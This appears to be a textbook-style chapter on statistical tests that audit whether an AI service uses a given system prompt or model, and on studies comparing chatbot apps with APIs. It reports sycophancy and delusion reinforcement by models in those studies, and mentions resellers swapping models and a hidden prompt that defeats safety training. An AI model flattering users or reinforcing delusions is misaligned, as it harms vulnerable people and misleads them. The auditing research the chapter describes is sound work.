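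Because of random sampling, two batches of answers differ a little even when they come from the same source. A two-sample test is used to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A permutation test is a two-sample test that estimates the differences chance would produce by reshuffling the answers between the two batches.

### Eight answers and 70 ways to split them

Suppose the candidate prompt is a recovered text with Harbour's warm tone but without the 60-word limit. The researcher asks the candle question four times on each side and counts the words in each answer.

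| Source | Words in each answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour's app | 38, 45, 51, 56 | 47.5 |
| API with the candidate prompt | 63, 70, 84, 95 | 78 |

The distance between the groups is the difference between their means, ignoring the sign, which is 30.5 words. If both sides had the same model, prompt and settings, the labels "app" and "API" would have nothing to do with length, and any four of the eight answers could equally well have come from the app. The number of ways to choose those four is

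8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

The researcher calculates the distance for each of the 70 splits. For example, exchanging the 56-word and 63-word answers gives means of 49.25 and 76.25, a distance of 27. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the one observed.

Of the 70 possible splits, only the observed one and its mirror image, in which the API gets the four short answers, reach a distance of 30.5. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. Because swapping the groups doesn't change the distance, four answers per side can't produce a smaller p-value.

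That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher would conclude that the two sides differ. But if the app had given the 63-word answer and the API the 56-word one, four splits would have been at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value would have been 4/70, or about 0.057, which is above the threshold. With three answers per side, there are only 20 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10 however different the answers are.

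### What more questions and answers add

When there are several questions, the researcher should shuffle answers only within each question. Like the pairing in the earlier example, this prevents differences between questions from affecting the comparison. Two questions with four answers per side allow 70 × 70 = 4,900 arrangements. If the distance is measured between the overall means, the smallest possible p-value is 2/4,900, or about 0.0004.

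Ten questions allow about 3 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so software tries a random sample of perhaps 1,000. If none is as extreme as the real data, dividing 0 by 1,000 gives a p-value of zero. This is slightly too low because the observed arrangement is itself one of the possibilities. Adding one to both numbers corrects this and gives 1/1,001.

A test that can produce a tiny p-value may still rarely do so. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose Harbour's true prompt produces flattery in 45% of answers and the candidate in 30%. A test that compares these rates has a power of about 35% with 50 independent answers per side, about 60% with 100, and about 88% with 200. New questions often help more than repeats of old ones, because a new question may involve an instruction that the others missed.

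Comparing word counts would reveal a missing word limit but not a change of tone that didn't affect length. Tests designed for language models therefore use the full text of each answer.

### Prompt Detective

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Detective, a statistical test of whether someone else's service uses a particular prompt. A company could use it to check whether a rival has copied its prompt, and a researcher could use it to test a candidate for Harbour's prompt.

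Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the procedure in full. The tester collects several answers to each question from both sides. An embedding model, such as a version of BERT, turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tester averages the vectors on each side to get μ₁ and μ₂ and calculates their cosine similarity:

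s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The similarity s equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, averages of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.96. To judge whether the observed s is low, the software shuffles the answers to each question between the two sides, recalculates s, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is no higher than the observed value. The software reports "Distinct prompts detected" if the p-value is below the threshold, and only "Insufficient evidence" if it is above.

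Because the test compares averages, it can miss some differences. If one prompt made half of Harbour's answers gushing and the rest stern, while another made every answer mildly warm, the two averages could be the same. Opposite changes on two questions could also cancel out.

Even so, the method is very sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that minor changes to a system prompt produce distinguishable sets of answers, and according to Kröger and Barkett even typing errors can be enough. This is useful for verifying the exact text, but it can be a nuisance to someone who only cares how Harbour treats its customers, because the test might reject a candidate over a misspelling whose effect no customer would notice.

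Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for ideological steering. They compared answers under a neutral prompt with answers under a version that added a religious identity or a belief in a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy prompts, they told the model to let its beliefs guide its answers without mentioning those beliefs. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to the prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. As a control, they used the same prompt on both sides of some comparisons.

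| Change to the prompt | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious identity | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious identity | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious identity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
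| Conservative Christian outlook | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged, or 2.6%. These error rates are very low, but the task was fairly easy. Giving a model a new worldview is a large change, and the questions were about religion, politics or general outlook, where such a change would show. The Grok result rests on a single modified prompt, tested repeatedly. The researchers also changed only the prompt, whereas someone comparing Harbour's app with an API can't be sure that both use the same model.

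The same test can detect unannounced changes without a candidate prompt. A researcher saves answers from Harbour's app this week and compares them with next week's. Repeated testing needs a stricter threshold than 0.05, because at that level a year of independent weekly comparisons has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm if nothing changes.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for a related problem. Many companies sell API access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and customers can't see whether a company has altered the weights to save money. The researchers compared answers from these APIs with answers from Meta's released weights.

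Their main statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares answers in pairs instead of averaging them first. Let P and Q be two sets of N answers, and let k(z, z′) measure how similar two answers are. Then

MMD = W(P) + W(Q) − 2B(P, Q)

W(P) = Σ k(z, z′) / [N(N − 1)], over all ordered pairs of different answers in P

B(P, Q) = Σ k(z, z′) / N², over all pairs with one answer from each set

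W is the average similarity within a set, and B is the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same source, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so the MMD should be close to zero.

The researchers define k as the number of positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token, and as zero for answers to different questions. Suppose Harbour's app returns "Great plan" and "Great idea", and the API returns "Risky plan" and "Risky idea" to the same question. The two answers within each set match in one position, so W is 1 for both sets. Of the four pairs with one answer from each set, two match in one position and two in none, so B is 0.5 and the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The researcher then shuffles the labels, as in the word-count example, to see how often chance would give a value that large.

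This measure of similarity also misses some differences. A source that returns "Great plan" half the time and "Risky idea" the other half has the same mix of words in each position as one that alternates between "Great idea" and "Risky plan". The true MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and chose the measure because it works well with few answers.

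They measured the test's power by altering models. Some altered versions stored the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. With 25 questions and an average of 10 answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. Power was lower when they compared characters instead of tokens, which a tester has to do if an API returns only plain text. The table shows how power rose with more answers when comparing characters.

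| Change to Llama 3 8B | 10 answers per question | 50 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 62% detected | 100% detected |
| 4-bit weights | 38% detected | 100% detected |
| 8-bit weights | 30% detected | 96% detected |
| None | 5% false alarms | 7% false alarms |

Using more questions, while keeping an average of 10 answers to each, also raised the power. None of these experiments changed a system prompt, so the percentages don't measure how often the test would detect a wrong candidate for Harbour.

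In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one provider. They flagged 11, including all four from Amazon Bedrock and all four from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity version's answers seemed less varied than they should have been, but the test can't show why.

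Before testing, they checked that their chat template produced the same number of prompt tokens as the APIs reported. The counts differed for Llama 3.1 because the default template inserted the current date and the APIs' template apparently did not, so they switched to a template that matched. Without that check, they might have compared different inputs and attributed the resulting differences to the providers' weights.

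Both tests need repeated answers from each side, which is laborious when a person has to collect a consumer app's answers by hand. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the service. The tester generates many answers from a local copy of the model, scores how predictable each answer is under that model, and notes where the service's answer ranks among them. If the two sources match, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near either end indicates a difference. In the paper's experiments, this test had more power than MMD for the same number of API requests, including when the service used a hidden system prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. However, it requires a model whose weights the tester can run, so it wouldn't work on ChatGPT or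 Claude.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied Model Equality Testing to what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they send the requests, often to customers in countries the official APIs don't serve. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and they tested three (A, E and H) against the official APIs. The questions came from a mathematics competition (AIME 2025), a graduate-level science test (GPQA) and two collections of harmful requests (AdvBench and JailbreakBench). The table shows the number of comparisons in which the test found a difference.

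| Reseller | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 19 of 22 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 22 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 14 of 22 |

In total, 40 of 66 tests were significant at the researchers' 0.05 threshold. If every endpoint had provided the official service, about three would have been significant by chance, so some resellers clearly weren't providing it.

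For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the test's result depended on the questions. The test found no difference for any of the three resellers on the mathematics questions, but it found one for all three on both collections of harmful requests. A separate method that identifies models from their answers classified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers provided the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

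The researchers also built six endpoints, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that secretly ran another. The test wrongly flagged the first three in 4.67% of trials and missed the substitutions in 18.67%. Even when GLM-4-9B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5, the test missed the substitution 18% of the time. Because the test can miss such a large change, a pass is weak evidence that two system prompts are identical.

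### When the test finds a difference

A low p-value shows that the two sets of answers probably came from different sources, but not why. The cause may be the system prompt, the checkpoint, the sampling settings, or the app's tools and memory. Gao and colleagues found that a difference in temperature alone (0.5 or 1.5 for one set and 1 for the other) led to rejection of the null hypothesis in 97% to 100% of trials.

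Conversely, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that a test for substituted models could report a difference when only the configuration had changed, which includes the system prompt and sampling settings. The test repeats very simple questions, such as asking the model to pick a number from a list, and compares how often each option comes up. For some models, a minor configuration change was enough to affect the result. They conclude that the test alone can't distinguish a different model from added tools or other changes to the service.

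To narrow down the causes, the researcher can turn off search and memory in the app and try the candidate prompt at several temperatures through the API. They should also compare two batches from the API under the candidate prompt. The two batches should rarely differ, and if they do, either the API changed between them or the test is faulty.

If adding "Answer in under 60 words" to the candidate makes the difference disappear, that supports the idea that the recovered text had lost a word limit. However, "Keep answers brief" might have worked as well. Trying edits until the test passes will eventually produce a pass by luck, so the final version needs a test on new answers.

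### When the test finds no difference

A test can give a high p-value even when the candidate prompt is wrong. The p-value also isn't the probability that the prompts match. When they do match, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better a sign of a match than 0.3.

The test may have missed a difference because it used too few answers, or because its questions didn't involve the part of the prompt that differed. If a recovered prompt includes an invented rule against giving financial advice, questions about holidays will not expose it. Some instructions apply only in rare circumstances, such as after a user mentions self-harm, and no number of answers to the candle question would reveal them.

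A service may also use several prompts, as Anthropic does on claude.ai. If Harbour used the true prompt from the earlier example in half its chats and the candidate in the rest, the rate of flattery in the app would be 37.5%, compared with 30% for the candidate alone. With 200 answers per side, the test's power would drop from about 88% to about 36%. The same difficulty arises when a provider replaces a model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to evade an audit, including random substitution, and found that tests such as MMD work against some of these but not others.

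The researcher can check how much evidence a pass provides by removing a sentence from the candidate prompt, such as "Encourage the user's plans", and measuring how often the test detects the change. Each trial compares the candidate with the altered version, using the same questions and the same number of answers as the real test. If the test detects the change in 95 of 100 trials, a pass against the app is decent evidence that no difference of that kind and size exists. With only 20 detections, a pass is very weak evidence of this.

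A study of sycophancy may not need identical prompts, only similar rates of flattery. The researcher can choose the largest acceptable difference, say 5 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. If both sides flatter the user 45% of the time, 200 answers per side give a margin of error of about 10 points for the difference, and reducing that to 5 takes about 760 per side.

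## How answers differ between consumer interfaces and APIs

A two-sample test can show that Harbour's app and an API give different answers, but not which of them flatters people more. Researchers have to score flattery on both routes to find that out, and few have done so. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs, although most of the public uses the apps. The route can affect accuracy as well as flattery, since Wang and colleagues found that APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the matching chat interfaces.

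### Twenty-turn conversations with ChatGPT

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API in conversations where a user drifts towards delusion. The 14 opening messages came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. In one, a person who has slept two hours says the elevators keep stopping on the floor they had in mind. Others concern vaccine contracts, UFOs and control of the weather.

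Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, played the user. It was instructed to trust the chatbot and let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it. The researchers tested two models through both the website and the API, with 14 openings each, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns. For the website, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next. For the API, the researchers used chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers so that developers can test the models used in ChatGPT.

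Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, calming things down, changing to a safer subject and referring the user to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per turn.

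| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, website | ChatGPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| All helpful behaviours | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Referral to help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference in harmful behaviour runs from about 1.4 to 9.2, so chance is a poor explanation. ChatGPT-5 looks worse on the website in the totals for both harmful and helpful behaviour, but this reversal is only suggestive because the intervals for both differences include zero (about −1.2 to 1.8 for harmful behaviour). These intervals treat the conversations as separate samples, and pairing the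 conversations by opening message might narrow the intervals.

Kirgis and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as much on the website as through the API. That ratio is unstable because the API average is so close to zero. An average of 0.02 over 280 replies is a total of about six points of referral strength, so six more mild referrals through the API would have halved the ratio. The difference between the two averages, 0.79, is a better summary, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.5.

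The access route also changes how much better the newer model looks. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API but by 69% on the website. Someone who tested only the API would have overestimated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

Only the opening message was identical on both routes, because Kimi K2 wrote each later message in response to the chatbot. If Harbour's app congratulates the candle seller while the API asks about savings, the seller's next message will probably be more excited in the app, which gives the app more excitement to encourage. This feedback is realistic, and it can make a small difference in the first reply grow. ChatGPT-4o's API reinforced delusions and escalated much more than the app at the start, but this gap had closed after about turn 15, so a five-turn test would have misrepresented the whole conversation.

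The researchers ran each opening once per condition, which gave them a small sample of fourteen conversations per condition. They also assumed that the models behind the consumer interface and the API were identical. Their API requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. Sending a second batch directly to OpenAI would have checked whether this made any difference.

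ChatGPT's website can also switch models. OpenAI had announced that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did this. Some of the website's referrals to help may therefore have come from a model other than GPT-4o. One research assistant wrote that a ChatGPT-4o conversation on the website "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o".

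### The same endpoint in August and October

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API conversations in early October 2025. SpiralBench had results from mid-August for the same 14 openings and two endpoints. When GPT-5 graded both sets, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but in October helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Human graders' scores for October give a smaller ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour, about 2.6 to 1, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

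The results for ChatGPT-4o through the API were roughly the same on both dates. A difference in test procedure would probably have affected both models, so it is a less likely explanation than a change at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", and that snapshot may have changed between the two dates. A change to any text that OpenAI inserts into requests could also explain the scores.

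A study that tested the API in August and the website in October would have reported that ChatGPT's website was far safer than the API, even though most of that gap came from the two months between the tests.

On 5 May 2026, between Klem and Peters' two rounds of data collection, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. Klem and Peters noticed the change and set their software to select GPT-5.3 explicitly. If they had kept using the default, half of their ChatGPT results would have come from GPT-5.5.

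### Four measures of social sycophancy

Klem and Peters tested four services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) for social sycophancy, a tendency to protect the user's self-image when criticism is warranted. They adapted the ELEPHANT benchmark, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members vote "You're the Asshole" (YTA) or "Not the Asshole" (NTA).

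For the first three measures, the researchers gave each model 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o then marked whether each reply

- validated the person's feelings or behaviour,
- softened its criticism or advice, which the benchmark calls indirectness, or
- accepted the person's framing of the situation instead of questioning it.

The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, uses 1,000 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. In one post, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner; in the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model can answer only YTA or NTA, so this measure doesn't need a judge. If the model answers NTA to both posts, it has sided with whoever was asking, and the pair counts as sycophantic.

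That makes 3,000 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt three times through each consumer interface and once through each API at its default settings. They also sent each prompt once at a temperature of 0 through every API except ChatGPT's, which didn't allow that setting, for a total of 57,000 responses. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic results through the API at default settings, then in the interface.

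| Service | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 74.8 → 92.3 | 62.8 → 92.7 | 20.4 → 44.6 | 63.6 → 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 → 92.7 | 33.1 → 64.3 | 44.9 → 59.9 | 22.1 → 38.3 | 45.4 → 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4 → 89.3 | 39.4 → 60.6 | 63.4 → 58.9 | 11.1 → 20.9 | 47.1 → 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7 → 89.8 | 40.3 → 45.9 | 62.0 → 63.1 | 82.3 → 43.0 | 68.3 → 60.5 |

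Thirteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The interface was more sycophantic in 11 of those, and the API was more sycophantic in the other two, Gemini's framing and DeepSeek's moral sycophancy. ChatGPT's validation rate was already 96% through the API, so it couldn't rise much in the interface.

The paper also reports odds ratios, the largest of which is 7.56 for ChatGPT's framing. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the ratio here is

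(0.927 / 0.073) / (0.628 / 0.372) ≈ 7.5

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT accepted the user's framing seven times as often in the interface. The rate rose from 63% to 93%, or by about half.

These results are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, who found little difference in sycophancy between consumer interfaces and APIs. Their graders looked for overt praise, in long conversations with older models, and a chatbot can accept someone's one-sided account of a quarrel without praising them.

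### DeepSeek's moral judgements

DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in its consumer interface. This is the largest difference in the study, and it accounts for the whole reversal in DeepSeek's pooled rate. On the other three measures combined, DeepSeek was slightly more sycophantic in its consumer interface, at about 66% against 64%. Its rate of moral sycophancy was almost four times that of the next highest model through the APIs, but a little below ChatGPT's in the consumer interfaces.

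Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's interface "appeared more principled" because it was less likely to change its verdict to suit the person asking. The measure can't quite establish that, because a model that answers NTA to nearly everything gets a high score whether or not its verdicts depend on who is asking. If a model answers NTA to any post with probability q, regardless of who is right, it clears both sides in q² of the pairs. That is about 83% when q is 0.91 and about 44% when q is 0.66, so a general shift towards harsher verdicts could produce roughly the observed drop with no gain in judgement. A model that always condemned both sides would score zero, the best possible score. Comparing how often DeepSeek reached the forum's verdict on each side of the conflict would distinguish better judgement from a general shift towards harsher verdicts.

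They also suggest that a Chinese developer might place more weight on social harmony, and so on consistent judgements. This cultural difference might help to explain why DeepSeek differs from ChatGPT. But the same company runs DeepSeek's app and its API, so the difference between those two must depend at least partly on how each is deployed.

### Repeated runs and temperature

Individual replies varied considerably between the three interface runs. GPT-4o gave the same label all three times for 75.8% of the combinations of model, prompt and measure. On indirectness, the figure was only 66.5%. The overall rates hardly changed, because shifts in one direction mostly cancelled shifts in the other. For example, DeepSeek's moral sycophancy rate was 43.3%, 42.5% and 43.3% in the three runs.

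When Klem and Peters compared each run separately with the API, 15 of the 16 conclusions about significance stayed the same. The exception was Gemini's framing, where the interface was lower by 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points. The 3.0-point difference wasn't significant, so a study with a single run could have reported either a significant difference or a nonsignificant one.

Replacing the API's default temperature with 0 didn't change which differences were significant for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's gap in moral sycophancy grew from 39 points to 46. Sampling could still be a cause of the gaps, because nobody outside the companies knows which temperature the apps use, and it may be higher than either API setting.

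### Refusals, warnings and hostile answers

Safety rules can differ between consumer interfaces and APIs too. *(S)elected Moderation*, by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports that Google's safeguards for questions about elections were present in Gemini's web version but missing from its API.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across a wider range of subjects. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website. Two of the researchers, working together, compared each pair of replies and decided which was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparison. The table leaves out the pairs in which a judge found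 no difference.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows show the same direction of difference, which Lipphardt and colleagues take as strong support for the claim that websites are stricter than APIs. Most of that support comes from the last row, Claude's, the only one with counts far outside what chance would produce. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 about 75% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time. Adding judges doesn't do much to rule out chance, since they all assessed the same single reply from each route.

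A fourth method, a classifier the researchers had trained to label single replies as moderated or not, gave mixed results. For ChatGPT, it labelled 86% of the website's replies as moderated and 26% of the API's. For Gemini, the order reversed, with 78% for the website and 89% for the API. The paper's combined figures for the two services, 82% for websites and 58% for APIs, hide this reversal.

The AI judges' label "more moderated" is also ambiguous, because their instructions counted warnings and disclaimers as well as refusals and missing detail. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the website. Longer replies have more room for warnings, so Claude may have marked some of ChatGPT's fuller answers as the more moderated ones. That would matter to someone studying tone, but it wouldn't show the loss of information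 that the paper warns about.

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs, and asked 15 volunteers to give the same ones to the chatbots they normally used. They compared the two sets of scores for seven models and found lower scores for aggression, hostility, suspicion and verbal hostility through the API. This surprised the researchers, because one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions.

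The gap between app and API scores is weak evidence that the route affects answers. The study had 15 volunteers for seven models, or about two people per model, and the researchers report no significance test for the gap. The aggression and hostility scores were also among those that varied most between repeated API runs. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the app prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's state. Some of the models also differed between routes, such as Qwen3-Max in the app and Qwen3-235B through the API.

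The volunteers used their own accounts in apps with memory functions, so the chatbots may have had information about them. Across all the questionnaires, the chatbots' scores correlated with their users' scores at 0.63. Most people score high on the same scales and low on the same others, so a chatbot that gave typical answers would correlate with almost anybody, even if it hadn't adapted to its user. Comparing each chatbot's scores with a different volunteer's would show how much of the correlation is specific to the chatbot's own user.

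### How graders can create or hide a gap

Most of these results depend on someone's judgement of what counts as sycophantic or moderated. Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

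| Study | Who graded | What they graded | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research assistants | Referral to help | 0.73 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research assistants | Sycophancy | 0.20 |
| Klem and Peters | Two people | Validation, indirectness, framing | 0.36 to 0.62 |
| Klem and Peters | Each person against GPT-4o | Validation, indirectness, framing | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | The researchers against GPT-4o or Claude | Which reply was more moderated | 0.04 to 0.24 |

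Kirgis and colleagues' graders could reliably recognise a referral to a crisis line, so the gap in help referral is more reliable than any of the study's findings about sycophancy. The main totals for helpful and harmful behaviour fall between the two in reliability. Their pattern was the same whether GPT-5 or either of the two human graders did the grading.

In Klem and Peters's validation sample, GPT-4o found sycophancy more often than people did. It marked 53% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while the two human graders marked 31% and 36%. The percentages in the earlier table are therefore probably too high, at least for framing and indirectness, but the gaps between routes could still be sound. Suppose the judge marks a share a of truly sycophantic replies and a share b of the others. If the true rate is t, the measured rate is

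b + (a − b)t

If a and b are the same on both routes, the measured gap is (a − b) times the true gap, so errors of this kind make a gap look smaller. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.3, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 10, and a true gap of zero is still measured as zero.

The comparison becomes unreliable if the judge makes different errors on the two routes. Lipphardt and colleagues found that apps and APIs can produce replies of different lengths, and a judge might mistake a longer, gentler reply for a softened one. If b were 0.3 for the API and 0.4 for the app, and the true rate were 30% on both, the app would appear 7 points more sycophantic. An error of that size could account for DeepSeek's 6-point gap in indirectness, but not ChatGPT's 30-point gap in framing. Moral sycophancy avoids the problem because the researchers could count the answers. It differed significantly between routes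 for all four services, which makes it the best evidence here that the route matters.

### What changed along with the route

The gaps between consumer interfaces and APIs have no consistent direction. ChatGPT-4o was more harmful through the API, while ChatGPT-5.3, Claude and Gemini were more morally sycophantic in their apps. The direction can also differ between two behaviours of the same model. In tests from the same few weeks, DeepSeek was about 6 points more indirect in the app than through the API, but 39 points less morally sycophantic. Researchers therefore can't estimate what an app's users see by applying a standard correction to API results.

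The hidden system prompt is an obvious possible explanation. Klem and Peters think that instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the extra sycophancy in most of the apps, and they cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. But they acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to any one feature of the apps with their study design. The other three studies have the same limitation, because several things changed at once in each.

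| Study | Text sent on the two routes | Model on the two routes | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Same opening, then different messages | Assumed identical; API reached through OpenRouter | ChatGPT may switch models in sensitive chats |
| Klem and Peters | Identical | Matched by name | Unknown temperature in the apps |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Same words in different positions | Matched by name | Possible product-level filters |
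| Fedorinina and colleagues | Different instructions | Names match only in part | Volunteers' own accounts, with memory functions |

Lipphardt and colleagues tried to keep the wording constant between the API and the website by telling both models that they were experts at responding to statements. Through the API, they sent this sentence as the system prompt, which gave it a developer's authority. On the website, they put it at the start of the user message, where it had only a user's authority.

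None of these studies varied the system prompt alone, so their results don't show how much of a gap it caused. ChatGPT's moral sycophancy was 24 points higher in the app than through the API. The app's system prompt might have added all 24 points, or it might have reduced sycophancy while a different checkpoint raised it.

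## Whether supplying the system prompt makes an API behave like the interface

If a hidden system prompt causes the gap between an app and an API, adding the same text to the API request should close it. Wang and colleagues measured the gap on nine tests for seven systems, then tried adding the prompt for five chat products.

### Seven systems and nine tests

The researchers tested GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, their software typed each question into the chat website five times and sent the same text through the API five times with no system prompt.

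They opened new accounts (five on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro) and gave all of a provider's accounts the same settings. They turned off memory, chat history and, for ChatGPT and Claude, every tool. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search. The software waited until all the sessions were ready for a question, then submitted it on both routes within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to come between the two submissions. Kirgis and colleagues had seen one API endpoint change its behaviour drastically in two months.

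Six of the tests are standard benchmarks, which the researchers cut from 28,659 questions to 858 especially informative ones. They added 200 questions each from BBQ and AA-Omniscience, and 100 pairs of Reddit conflicts to measure moral sycophancy as Klem and Peters did. The table gives the average score of the seven systems. On the Reddit pairs, the score is the share without sycophancy, so higher is better on every row.

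| Test | What it asks for | API | Interface | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answers to science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Solutions to school mathematics problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible way to continue a text | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Answers in 57 academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that avoid common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
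| WinoGrande | The right name or noun for a blank | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| BBQ | Answers that don't rely on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts, without options to choose from | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
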